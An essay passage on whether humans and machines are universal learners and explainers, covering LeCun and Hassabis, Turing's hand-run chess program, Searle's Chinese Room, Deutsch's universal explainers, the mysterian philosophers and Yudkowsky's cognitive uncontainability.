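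Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that a general system can in theory learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data, and that brains and AI models are approximately Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

LeCun replied on X that a properly trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is clearly Turing-complete. He thought this was irrelevant because such a person would be hopelessly inefficient at most computational problems, and so would do badly whenever resources are limited, as in chess.

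LeCun and Hassabis hardly disagree on this point, because Hassabis is describing what a system could do with enough time and LeCun is describing what it can do in the time it has. But Hassabis claims more than Turing completeness supports when he writes of *learning* anything computable. A Turing-complete system can run any program someone gives it, but this doesn't guarantee it can find the right program from examples.

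### A million optic-nerve fibres

LeCun also offered a mathematical argument about how many categories the brain could sort visual patterns into. An earlier version appears in AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. Suppose each fibre is either on or off, and the brain has to determine whether the resulting pattern belongs to some category, such as "contains a face". The argument concerns the number of different categories that are possible.

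With two fibres there are four patterns: both off, both on, and two with one on. A category says yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2⁴ = 16 categories. Three fibres give eight patterns and 256 categories, and five give 32 patterns and more than four billion categories. A million fibres give 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns, and the number of categories is 2 to the power of *that*. (In the podcast LeCun gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ as the number of categories, but this is the number of patterns.)

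A brain can recognise only a vanishingly small share of these categories, from which LeCun concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized". The arithmetic is sound. To specify an arbitrary category, we need one bit for each pattern, and no brain has nearly enough bits. But we can do the same sum for other machines:

| System | Bits it can hold |
|---|---|
| human brain, with 10¹⁴ synapses of about 5 bits each | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
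| Mistral Large 4, if each weight has 16 bits | about 1.7 × 10¹³ |
| any process we could ever observe | about 10¹²² |
| *needed for an arbitrary category* | *a number with 301,030 digits* |

The figures for the brain come from Zheng and Meister, who call them a large overestimate. Aaronson cites the limit of 10¹²² from cosmology. A computer built from everything in the observable universe would therefore still fall short by a factor with more than 300,000 digits. By this standard every physical machine is extremely specialised, and a brain is hardly further from universal than the largest computer that physics allows. We can't tell from this count whether people are more specialised than machines, or whether any machine will surpass people.

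Most of the categories are also useless, arbitrary lists of patterns with no rule shorter than the list itself. No machine could store most of these lists either. LeCun suggests that we overlook the categories because we can't imagine tasks beyond our comprehension, which may be true of some of them.

LeCun's other example is better evidence of specialisation. He argues that if a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and reconnected the fibres in a random order, the child would never see as well as other people. His reason is that neurons in the visual cortex mostly connect to their neighbours, and signals from points that are close together in the world would now arrive far apart. Nobody has done this experiment, but the reasoning is plausible.

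In principle, someone with a list of which fibre went where could put a million points back in order by hand. At five seconds per point, this would take 58 days of nonstop work for each image.

### No free lunch

Hassabis granted LeCun one limitation, based on the no-free-lunch theorem, which is that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known theorems of this name in the 1990s. In the version for learning, no method is better than any other at predicting cases it hasn't seen if every possible function counts equally.

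In the two-fibre example, suppose a learner has seen the correct answers for three of the four patterns and has to guess the last. Two of the 16 categories fit what it has seen, one that includes the last pattern and one that excludes it. Any guess is right for one category and wrong for the other, so across the two, even a brilliant learner does no better than chance.

The tasks people care about aren't spread evenly over all possible functions. A picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat if we change one pixel. In a typical function from LeCun's count, changing that pixel is as likely to change the answer as swapping in a completely different picture. A learning algorithm that tends to give similar pictures similar answers will do well on the tasks people care about and badly on those functions.

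The theorem applies equally to brains and computers. A machine could be better than people at learning every task that either will ever face, and the theorem would only require it to be worse at functions nobody will ever need.

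## Running a program, finding it and understanding it

A universal machine can run any program written on its tape. Turing's proof that such machines exist doesn't supply the programs or a way for the machine to look for them. Chess illustrates the difference between running a program and finding one, because Turing once ran a chess program by hand.

### A chess program on paper

In 1948 Turing and his friend David Champernowne wrote the rules of a chess program, later called Turochamp, that no computer could run yet. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) reports that Turing did the arithmetic with pencil and paper and needed more than half an hour per move. Playing this way, he beat Champernowne's wife, a beginner, and in 1952 he lost to a colleague, Alick Glennie.

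Under the rules, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight 3, a bishop 3½, a rook 5 and a queen 10. The player follows captures ahead until no more are possible, then picks the move that leads to the best balance of pieces. If several moves are equally good, a second score decides between them, based on factors such as how freely the pieces can move and how exposed the king is.

In 2004 programmers at the software company ChessBase turned these rules into a working program. Its choices differed from Turing's recorded moves in ten places, beginning with the first. Turing had moved the pawn in front of his king two squares, but the program chose to move it one. A pawn earns 0.2 points for each square it advances. The program scores the danger to the king by placing an imaginary queen on the king's square, counting the squares she could move to, and subtracting the square root of that number. Moving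 the pawn one square gives the queen one square, for a score of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, while moving it two squares gives her two, for a score of 0.4 − 1.4 = −1. The rest of the score is the same either way, so the shorter move scores higher.

Mathias Feist, who wrote the ChessBase version, thinks Turing rejected the shorter move without doing this sum, because he knew as a chess player that the king's safety doesn't matter yet on the first move. If so, a beginner who did every sum would have followed the program more faithfully than Turing did.

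Given a champion-level engine's code and enough time to follow it, the same beginner would play the engine's moves. The beginner could not have chosen those moves without the code, and might not understand their purpose even after playing them.

As long as the person following the listing makes no mistakes, the strength of the play depends entirely on the listing. If a grandmaster takes the beginner's place and follows the same listing, the moves stay the same. If the beginner follows Turochamp's rules instead, the moves become much worse.

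A defender of the argument could say that we often credit people with what they do with tools. For example, we say an accountant can add up ten thousand figures even if she uses a spreadsheet. In this sense, the beginner and the listing together can play champion-level chess. But the program can't outplay this pair because the pair includes the program. It might still outplay the beginner, or anyone else, playing without it.

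Some people also believed that a program could never play chess better than the person who wrote it. In 1953 Turing compared this to the claim that no animal can swallow an animal heavier than itself. He thought both claims were false, and that people accept them too easily because they expect a slick proof. A fast machine might look one move further ahead than its author could in the same time. Still, he called Turochamp a caricature of his own play, and unlike the people who build neural networks, he already had the knowledge that his program contained.

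### Where the program comes from

A person with unlimited time might not need anyone else's chess program, because they could use a simple rule for perfect play that Turing described. They would follow every possible continuation to the end of the game, mark each final position as a win, draw or loss, and work backwards to the present position. People can use this rule in noughts and crosses, but Turing wrote that in chess it is "of merely academic interest", because there are far too many continuations.

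A person with unlimited time could also write out every possible program in order of length and try each one. The list would eventually include excellent programs for almost anything, though there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits alone, a number with 302 digits. But the person would need a way to recognise the good programs. They could compare chess programs by having them play each other. To recognise a good Portuguese translation program, they would need to know Portuguese or have many correct translations to compare with the program's.

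Training is also a search, but it uses each error to decide how to change the weights instead of trying programs one by one. Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and multiplies its input by *w*. Its only training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low. The training rule is to multiply this error by the input, take a tenth of the result, and add it to *w*. This adds 0.8, so *w* becomes 1.8. The next two rounds bring it to 2.28 and 2.568, and it keeps getting closer to 3. The person who wrote the training rule didn't have to know that 3 was the right weight, because that information was in the example.

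The largest language models have around a trillion weights, and the largest training runs take on the order of 10²⁶ operations. The training examples come from more text than anyone could read. Fifteen trillion tokens would take about 86,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleep, assuming four tokens for every three words.

The code that multiplies and adds the numbers is short by comparison, and training doesn't change it. It produces gibberish with random weights but can translate Portuguese once the weights are trained. A person who knows how to do a forward pass is therefore roughly like a universal machine with no program on its tape.

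A person could also do the training by hand, as the Hacker News commenter encyclopedism imagined, but it would take nearly 50 billion billion years at the clerk's rate of 15 seconds per operation. Anyone who makes this reply concedes that the person would end up with a program they couldn't have designed. If following the training rule counts as finding the program, a machine that follows it can find programs too, and finding them requires no insight. Otherwise, the person hasn't found the program either.

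People did invent the training procedure, and it seems fair to give them some credit for what it finds. Turing considered a chess program that tries different values for the pieces and keeps the ones that work best, and asked who should get the credit if it found something new and interesting. He compared the programmer to a defence minister who had the good idea of ordering research into a counter to the bow and arrow, though somebody else then invented the shield.

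### Understanding every rule

Eric Holloway, a computer engineer, argues that anyone who can run a program can also understand it. In Mind Matters' *Computers Are Getting Faster But Are They Getting Smarter?*, he says that the parts of a Turing machine are so simple that we can always completely understand its operation. He calls a system smart only if it can produce unexpected output even after we know all its parts and interactions, and he concludes that no computer will ever be smart.

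We can understand every rule a program follows without knowing what the program will do. For example, one procedure starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats this with the result. Starting from 6, we get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Starting from 27, the numbers climb as high as 9,232 and take 111 steps to reach 1. Every starting number that anyone has tried leads to 1, but nobody has proved that all of them do, even though a child can understand the rules. If we fully understood a neural network's trillion weights, we could still have far more questions of this kind about what it will do.

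### The stadium

Other people accept that someone can run a program without understanding it, and use this as evidence that the program doesn't understand anything either. An early example is *The Game* (1961), a short story by a Soviet physicist who wrote under the name Anatoly Dneprov. In it, 1,400 young mathematicians sit in rows in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for about four hours. Each person follows a small rule. The narrator drops every digit after the fourth and tells the girl in front of him the remaining digits.

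The next day Professor Zarubin, who organised the game, tells the players that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, although none of them knows Portuguese. Together they had acted as a Soviet computer called the Ural. The Georgian delegation had the program, the Ukrainians the grammar and the Russians the dictionary. The last word of the translation was nonsense because somebody broke the rules, and the narrator immediately thinks of the girl.

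Zarubin concludes that machines can't think, because the translation required no thinking. A delegate called Golovin objects that the players acted as single neurons, and nobody believes that a single neuron has thoughts. Zarubin answers that the air in the stadium must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" that the players knew nothing about. Golovin sits down, but Zarubin has only made the idea sound silly without refuting it, because a translator can know Portuguese even though no single neuron in the translator's brain does.

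### Searle's room

*John Searle's Chinese Room, and Its Predecessor, a Short Story "The Game"*, a 2021 conference paper, calls Dneprov's version largely unknown. The American philosopher John Searle made a similar argument famous in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), where he responded to claims about programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Readers can infer without being told that he didn't eat it, and the programs could make such inferences too.

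Searle imagines being locked in a room with a large amount of Chinese writing, which he can't read. People outside pass him more Chinese, along with rules in English for matching some shapes with others and handing certain shapes back. Without his knowledge, they call the papers a story and questions, and call what he hands back the answers. Eventually the rules become so good that nobody can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that a computer running the same rules as a program wouldn't understand Chinese either, since it would have nothing that he lacks.

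The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates this narrow conclusion about programs from Searle's broader one, that minds must result from biological processes that computers can at best simulate.

The best-known objection is the systems reply, which is close to Golovin's. It holds that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head, and even leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese, so he thinks nothing in the system could understand it.

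This last step doesn't follow, because a program can have features that the machine running it lacks. None of the 22 rules of Rogozhin's universal machine is about chess, but with the right tape the machine will run a program that has rules about bishops. Similarly, a man who had memorised the Chinese program might not understand Chinese even if the program did. He would answer correctly if we asked him in Chinese whether the man in the story ate the hamburger, but he would have no idea what we were talking about if we asked him in English.

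Searle considers the possibility that two systems share his head, one for English and one for Chinese. He objects that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggles follow which. He adds that if we say that anything that processes inputs by a program understands, we may have to say the same of his stomach. The stomach is a poor comparison, since it can't answer questions about a story. The systems reply shows that asking the man can't settle whether the system understands, but Searle is right that it doesn't prove that the system does.

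*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) looks at the rulebook instead. A Chinese speaker can add 7,823 and 4,567, so the rulebook has to produce 12,390, as well as the correct sum for any other numbers a visitor chooses. There are 10⁴⁰ pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits, so the book can't list all the answers. It needs a method of addition, and methods for everything else native speakers can discuss. Such a book would have to contain far more than Searle's talk of squiggles suggests, though people can still deny that it amounts to understanding.

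### The Paper Test

William Briggs, a statistician who blogs as wmbriggs, offers a version in which nobody calculates anything. In *The Paper Test Shows Why AGI Is Not Possible*, he asks us to write down every 1 and 0 inside a computer, using a new sheet of paper at each tick of its clock, and then view the sheets as a flip book. He argues that the paper has the same content as the computer had but isn't alive, conscious or intelligent, so the computer isn't either. He infers that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people do, will never arrive, and that there is no reason for "concern".

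But the flip book only records what the computer did. Changing a digit on sheet 40 leaves sheet 41 the same, whereas a change inside a running computer can affect everything it does afterwards. Similarly, a film of a grandmaster can't respond if we make a different move, but that doesn't show that the grandmaster can't play chess.

Briggs could repair the test by having a person work out each sheet from the one before. The paper would then respond to changes as the computer does. But the test would be a version of Searle's room, and supporters of the systems reply would again ask about the person and the paper together.

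### Applying the test to a brain

Many people objected to Briggs that brains are made of atoms, and no atom is conscious. If someone could calculate on paper everything that happens in a brain, the Paper Test would seem to show that brains don't think. Brains do think, so anyone who relies on the test must also assume either that brain processes aren't computable or that the physical medium matters.

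Briggs chooses the first option. He argues that a computer moves between separate states at the ticks of a clock, whereas a brain changes continuously and nobody could write down its exact state, even with unlimited paper.

This may well be true, but it doesn't make the brain's activity impossible to calculate. Planets also move continuously, and astronomers calculated their positions by hand for centuries without writing down any exact position. The Paper Test would fail for brains only if thinking depended on differences too small for any written number to capture. The brain is noisy, and noise tends to blur such differences, as it does in Maass and Orponen's networks. Briggs also appeals to quantum effects, but a clerk could calculate their probabilities and toss coins to choose the outcomes, as for a chatbot's random choices. Lucas and Penrose believe that minds do something no program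 can. If they are right, Briggs's premise is true, but nobody has shown that they are.

His defence also falls short of his conclusion that AGI is impossible. If separate states and clock ticks are what stop a laptop from thinking, the Paper Test gives us no reason to believe that an analog computer couldn't think, because an analog computer can work with continuous voltages and no clock.

Holloway's argument has a similar gap. He says that a Turing machine can model all physical phenomena, and that nothing a Turing machine can model is smart. If brains are physical, people aren't smart either. He can avoid this conclusion by holding that the mind is more than physical, but he would need to argue for that separately.

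Searle chooses the second option. His critics proposed a program that simulates every firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replied by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Chinese questions go in and correct answers come out, but Searle finds it absurd to say that the man and the pipes understand Chinese. He thinks the simulation copies only the pattern of the firings and leaves out the brain's power to cause understanding.

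He doesn't claim that only brains have this power. He says Martians might have minds with a different chemistry, just as photosynthesis might be possible without chlorophyll, and calls this an empirical question. But he doesn't accept correct behaviour as proof of understanding, so it is hard to see what an experiment would measure.

In one argument against Searle's view, surgeons replace someone's neurons with silicon parts, a few at a time, and each part affects its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) describes a version called Dancing Qualia, in which even a radical change in the person's experience would be undetectable. The person would go on saying that everything looked normal. This seems so strange that many people conclude the experience wouldn't change at all. Searle could accept the strangeness, because he already believes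 that a system can say all the right things without having a mind.

Even a proof that brains are computable wouldn't settle whether a computation could think. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that computability is only one of several claims behind computational functionalism, the view that a mental state is what it is because of its computational role. Someone could agree that a clerk can calculate everything a brain does but deny that the calculation would think. Most participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, favoured the view that computers could in principle have subjective experience. The survey also lists doubts, including that experience may require a biological medium.

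### Correct answers without understanding

Even if Searle is right that the room understands nothing, its answers are as good as a native speaker's, because he assumed they were. A visitor who asks whether the man in the story ate his hamburger will get the right answer.

Searle's argument still applies if the answers are better than any person's. We could replace the Chinese stories with chess positions in an unfamiliar notation, and the rulebook with the code of a champion-level chess engine. With enough time, Searle would beat everyone without knowing that he was playing chess. Similarly, if he had a rulebook for designing better batteries than any engineer could, he would produce designs that worked without knowing what a battery was for. Someone who thinks superhuman machines are possible can therefore accept everything Searle says about understanding.

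Understanding can affect performance. A student who memorises formulas without understanding them will often fail when the exam has a new kind of question. But *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that whether a machine understands depends on which account of understanding we use. On model-based accounts, for example, a system may lack understanding because it has no satisfactory internal model of the world, which would lead to wrong answers sooner or later. The Chinese room can't show that computers lack this kind of understanding, since the room gives the right answers. We have to test a machine's answers to find out whether it lacks a kind of understanding that affects them, and it can do without any kind that doesn't.

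In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller described a case in which they do expect wrong answers. They imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus listens in, learns which messages tend to follow which, and starts to reply in place of one of them. It does well at small talk. Then the other person reports an angry bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail because it has never connected the words with anything in the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses their argument as part of a debate that still deeply divides the field.

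Chatbots can often give sensible advice about bears, but unlike the octopus, they have read a great deal about them. Either way, we can check a prediction like this by asking questions and reading the replies.

Turing had already separated these issues in 1953. He believed that people could build a machine whose answers nobody could distinguish from a man's, but admitted that he knew of no convincing argument either way. He wrote that he would never know whether a machine could have feelings like ours, just as he would never be quite certain that other people feel as he does. Briggs treats the two questions as one when he argues that computers have no minds and so nobody needs to worry about them, but a program without a mind can still win a chess game or break into a bank's computers.

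## Whether some ideas could be beyond any human

Someone can run a program by hand without understanding any of it, so hand simulation can't show that people could understand every idea a machine might have. Deutsch defends that stronger claim by arguing that people are universal explainers, beings that can create and understand any explanation that can be understood at all. If he is right, an artificial intelligence might think faster than people and remember more, but it could never have an idea they couldn't understand.

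### Deutsch's two kinds of universality

Deutsch made the argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and has repeated it since. It has three steps:

1. People are computationally universal: with enough time and memory, they can run any program.
2. People are also explanatorily universal: they can create and understand any explanation that any other being can.
3. So a thinking machine could differ from people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both.

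David Deutsch's essay "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form, bases computational universality on physics. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can imitate whatever the laws of physics make an object do, in as much detail as we like. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes him as saying that this was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s using the quantum theory of computation.

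Deutsch can't base his case for explanatory universality on computational universality alone, because a laptop is computationally universal too, and he doesn't think that laptops explain anything. In *Creative blocks*, he writes that what sets human brains apart is "qualitatively different" from everything else that programs do. He gives several other reasons for explanatory universality.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* discusses Deutsch's reply. If we lack only speed or memory, Deutsch argues, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something that no automation could supply, part of the world has no explanation, and he thinks that believing this amounts to believing in the supernatural.

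Something can have an explanation that one species can't understand. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, though there is nothing supernatural about it. Deutsch would answer that chimpanzees don't create explanations at all. According to The Deep Dish's *Book review*, he thinks a being either has this ability or lacks it, and one that has it faces no further limits.

To make this plausible, Deutsch compares it with other sudden jumps to universality. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but the digits 0 to 9 are enough to write any whole number. He thinks a small change in our ancestors' brains similarly made every explanation available to us. "Creative Blocks" adds that the information behind this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

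The comparison also suggests how Deutsch could be wrong. A system can cover everything of one kind and still miss things of another. The ten digits can express every whole number, but no finite string of them, even with a decimal point, equals exactly one third. And if a small change in DNA once made so much difference, another might too. Deutsch is tentative about whether every AI would make the whole jump to universality. He says in the book that levels between an AI and a universal explainer are conceivable, but that he knows of no plausible argument that the abilities involved can be achieved separately.

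Another reason comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that all new knowledge comes from making guesses and criticising them. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, infers that every thinking being, human or artificial, must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way. Even if two beings both work this way, one of them may never make the guess that solves a given problem.

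Deutsch also puts the burden of proof on his opponents. He told Patel that anyone who claims something is impossible needs to explain why. Mathematicians have such an explanation for the statements they call undecidable, but a general feeling that it would be arrogant to expect to understand everything is not an explanation. Deutsch conceded that his own view is philosophical and that no experiment could prove it wrong.

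The 2019 essay also contains a shorter argument that seems to skip explanatory universality: all thinking is computation, and any universal computer can emulate any other, "hence human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory. This is true if "think" means "run the program for", but by that definition Searle thinks in Chinese when he follows the rules in his Chinese room, even though he doesn't understand the language. To conclude that people could understand whatever a machine thinks, Deutsch still needs explanatory universality.

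### Explanations too big for a brain

A commenter on LessWrong argued against Deutsch that limits of quantity amount to limits of kind, because a finite memory restricts which theories a person can entertain. If the shortest statement of some explanation took a trillion bits, a person would need about 3,200 years to take it in at the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour. At 45 bits per second, the top of their range for reading, it would take about 700 years. Someone awake for 16 hours a day takes in about 17 billion bits in 80 years at the slower rate.

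Another commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* answered that people don't have infinite memory but can make more whenever they need it. This addresses storage, but not the time it takes to read what is stored or the need to hold enough of it in mind at once to see how the parts fit together.

*At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) points out that time can also matter because people may need to solve a problem to be able to keep solving problems at all. If an epidemic will kill everyone within fifty years, and the explanation of how to stop it takes 700 years to read, nobody will ever understand it.

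Deutsch answers that people could enlarge their brains. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* objects that a radically enlarged person would be a different kind of intelligence, so what that person understood would not show what humans can understand. It is hard to say how much change would make someone a different kind of intelligence. A child who can't follow calculus grows into an adult who can, and nobody thinks the adult is a different kind of being. But the adult's understanding doesn't help the child, and an enlarged successor's understanding would help us only if the successor could explain the idea in a way we could follow.

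People who can check every step of an argument may still not grasp the whole. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the two smaller numbers add up to the square of the largest. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that every whole number from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

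Their computer-generated proof took up about 200 terabytes. A schoolchild could check any single step, but reading the whole proof at 45 bits per second would take more than a million years. At the end, the reader would know that the colouring fails at 7,825. They would probably understand no better than before why it fails there and not at some other number, and there may be no better reason than the long list of cases.

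### Concepts we may be unable to form

Some philosophers think that human understanding is limited by the kind of brain we have, and that a bigger brain of the same kind wouldn't help. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) discusses several of these "new mysterians". The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks it is a truism that human understanding has limits, since our minds are biological organs and every organ is good at some things and bad at others. Dogs will never understand prime numbers, and on this view we should expect that there is something we will never understand either. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds that our ancestors didn't need to understand the universe to have children, so natural selection would not have favored spending resources on a brain that could.

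The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued more generally that any finite thinking system has some built-in structure, which restricts the thoughts it can have. This applies to artificial minds as much as to ours, so on his view there are also thoughts that a given machine can't have. People and machines might then each have ideas that the other lacks.

Colin McGinn, who coined the term "cognitive closure" for such limits, gives conscious experience as an example. He thinks people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine. We understand a clock this way once we see how each gear turns the next. McGinn argues that conscious experience doesn't result from parts of the brain in any way that fits this pattern. It could have a natural explanation that human minds can't form.

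Deutsch replies that the missing hardware could be added to a human brain. If aliens had a special brain region that gave them a concept we lack, the region would have to work by receiving and sending signals. An artificial device could compute the same signals, and surgeons could connect it to a human brain. He told Patel that someone born without the brain hardware for love could come to feel love in this way. If this is right, no concept is permanently limited to one species. But if we would need an implant to have a concept, that concept is beyond the brains we have now, which is what the mysterians claim.

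Boudry and colleagues think the mysterians confuse two limits. One is *representational* closure, where people could never arrive at the correct theory of something. The other is *imaginative* closure, where they could have the correct theory but never grasp it intuitively. Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube. Nobody can picture one as we picture a cube, yet we can easily count its corners and edges.

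A person can count the corners and edges of a tesseract by starting with a square, which has 4 corners and 4 edges. Dragging the square in a new direction makes a cube. The starting and finishing squares have 8 corners and 8 edges between them, and 4 more edges join their matching corners, so the cube has 8 corners and 12 edges. Dragging the cube in another new direction makes a tesseract. The starting and finishing cubes have 16 corners and 24 edges between them, and 8 more edges join their matching corners, so the tesseract has 16 corners and 32 edges. The same method works in five dimensions or fifty.

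McGinn cites the confusion people feel when they think about consciousness as evidence that we can't understand it. Boudry and colleagues answer that people feel similar confusion about quantum mechanics, which still makes extremely accurate predictions. The confusion is at best evidence of imaginative closure, an inability to picture something. If people could state, test and use a machine's theories without picturing them, the machine would be less alien than the mysterians' comparison with dogs suggests.

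In another thought experiment, alien anthropologists visit Earth 40,000 years ago. They might note that human brains evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time. Our brains have hardly changed since then, but we have the theory of relativity. This is a good warning against hasty predictions, but it is weaker evidence that no limits exist, because we can list only the strange ideas that people have managed to reach.

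*How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (Vlerick 2017) argues that biology constrains our science without closing off parts of the world to us. In separate work, Vlerick and two collaborators think that to show a problem is a permanent mystery, a mysterian must show that no possible combination of tools would bring us any closer to solving it. That is a lot to demand, but it is fair to ask of McGinn, who names a particular problem. Someone who claims only that *some* explanation is beyond us doesn't need to know which one it is.

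### What tools and other people add

Much of what people understand depends on tools. Anyone who has learned long multiplication can work out that 47 × 23 is 1,081, but the same method is much harder to use when the numbers are written in Roman numerals, as XLVII and XXIII. Boudry and colleagues mention writing, mathematics, computer models and scientific instruments, and emphasise that people can combine such tools with no obvious limit. They suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, with fixed limits, while people with their culture are like universal computers.

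They also count other people among the tools. Probably no physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that thousands of collaborators detected in 2012 with an enormous machine. But physicists understand it collectively, because each detail is clear to somebody.

When physicists understand something collectively, each knows what her own part is for and can tell when a neighbouring part gives an absurd result, whereas the 1,400 people in Dneprov's stadium translated a sentence without knowing it. Still, if a trillion-bit explanation needs a thousand specialists, none of them understands the whole. An AI that held all of it in one mind might notice connections that no two specialists ever discuss.

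The reply also becomes weaker as the tools do more of the thinking. Paper only stores what people write on it, while a climate model does calculations that people chose but could never finish themselves. If an AI invents a theory and is the only team member that understands it, then the team understands the theory only in the sense that a beginner following a chess engine's code plays like a champion.

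If there is a limit to what humans can understand, Boudry and colleagues expect each advance to take more effort than the last, without progress ever suddenly stopping. The physicist Max Planck had already written that every advance makes the next task harder and dividing up the work more necessary. Intuition can also improve along the way. Beginners in quantum mechanics have to trust the calculations, but with expertise they can often sense that an answer is wrong before doing them.

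### When large ideas compress

People also cope with large ideas by shortening them. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line and replaces shelves of tables of planetary positions. If every large idea could be shortened like this, the size of our brains wouldn't matter much.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and it measures how far the data can be compressed. A very short program can produce a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, by printing "01" half a million times. The first million digits of pi look random, but a short program can produce them too.

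Most strings of digits have no such program. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, and each program produces at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by even 11 bits. This proves that long strings without short descriptions exist, but it doesn't give an example of one.

The world isn't a random string, though, and an explanation can leave out details. A litre of air contains about 25 billion trillion molecules, but an engineer who wants to know how hard it pushes on a piston needs only a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, because the positions of individual molecules don't noticeably affect the force.

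Compression fails when the details matter. A translator can't deduce from any theory of Portuguese that *cão* means "dog", and so needs a long list of words as well as the grammar. But a list is easy to use even if it is too long to remember, because the translator can look up one word and ignore the rest. An explanation would be beyond us if it were long, couldn't be shortened, and couldn't be divided up because every part depended on all the others. Nobody knows how common such explanations are.

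A short description doesn't guarantee understanding either. The rules of chess, together with Turing's rule for working backwards from every possible ending, describe perfect play in a page or two, but nobody has the time to work out what they imply. Similarly, a fairly short search program can generate the 200-terabyte proof. For people to grasp an idea, its description has to both be short and lead to the answers they want in a reasonable number of steps.

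A theorem about these lengths gives Deutsch some support. For any two languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the same thing differ by at most a fixed amount. If an AI can state an idea in a thousand symbols of its own code, people can state it in those thousand symbols plus a dictionary that defines the code. So every idea that a digital machine can state also has a finite statement in human terms.

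A dictionary of the machine's concepts might be too long for a person to learn. In the worst case, those concepts would depend on everything the machine has learned, and the dictionary would be about as long as its weights. For Mistral Large 4 that is about 17 trillion bits, which would take a person more than 50,000 years to absorb at 10 bits per second. The part needed for any one idea may be far shorter, but we can't always find out, because no program can determine the shortest description of every string. So when people fail to find a short explanation, one may still exist.

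### Differences of quantity and kind

Bostrom defines a *quality* superintelligence as a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better, whereas a speed superintelligence only does the same thinking faster. He suggests comparing people with elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain running a million times faster still wouldn't discover quantum theory. Perhaps a machine could be as far above us as we are above the chimpanzee.

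Deutsch agrees about the fast chimpanzee but explains it differently. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons, although he thought it would be deeply immoral to try. He thinks apes lack a program that humans have, and that there is no further program that humans lack. Bostrom's comparison shows that a large difference of this kind has occurred once, which is some reason to take seriously the possibility of another, but it doesn't show that a further program exists.

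The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) describes a related idea that doesn't require a difference in kind. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, he calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, since it will make moves the novice never thought of. The novice can easily contain it outside the game, because all it does is make chess moves.

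*Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the website Arbital, gives the usual reason people can't foresee everything an agent might do, which is that the agent is smarter than they are. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. But an agent that is worse than people overall could also do things they can't foresee, if it searches among possibilities that people find hard to think about.

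A good player can often see the point of a surprising move afterwards. Yudkowsky also describes a stronger case, in which people might not recognise a solution even if someone showed it to them in advance. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares this to someone in the eleventh century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner. An air conditioner cools a room by compressing a fluid and letting it expand. Someone who doesn't know that this changes the fluid's temperature could study every pipe in the drawing without guessing that the machine makes cold air.

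*Strong uncontainability* concedes that no agent, however clever, can do anything incomprehensible in noughts and crosses, because people already know every possible game. Incomprehensible actions are more likely in areas such as human psychology, where we don't know all the rules.

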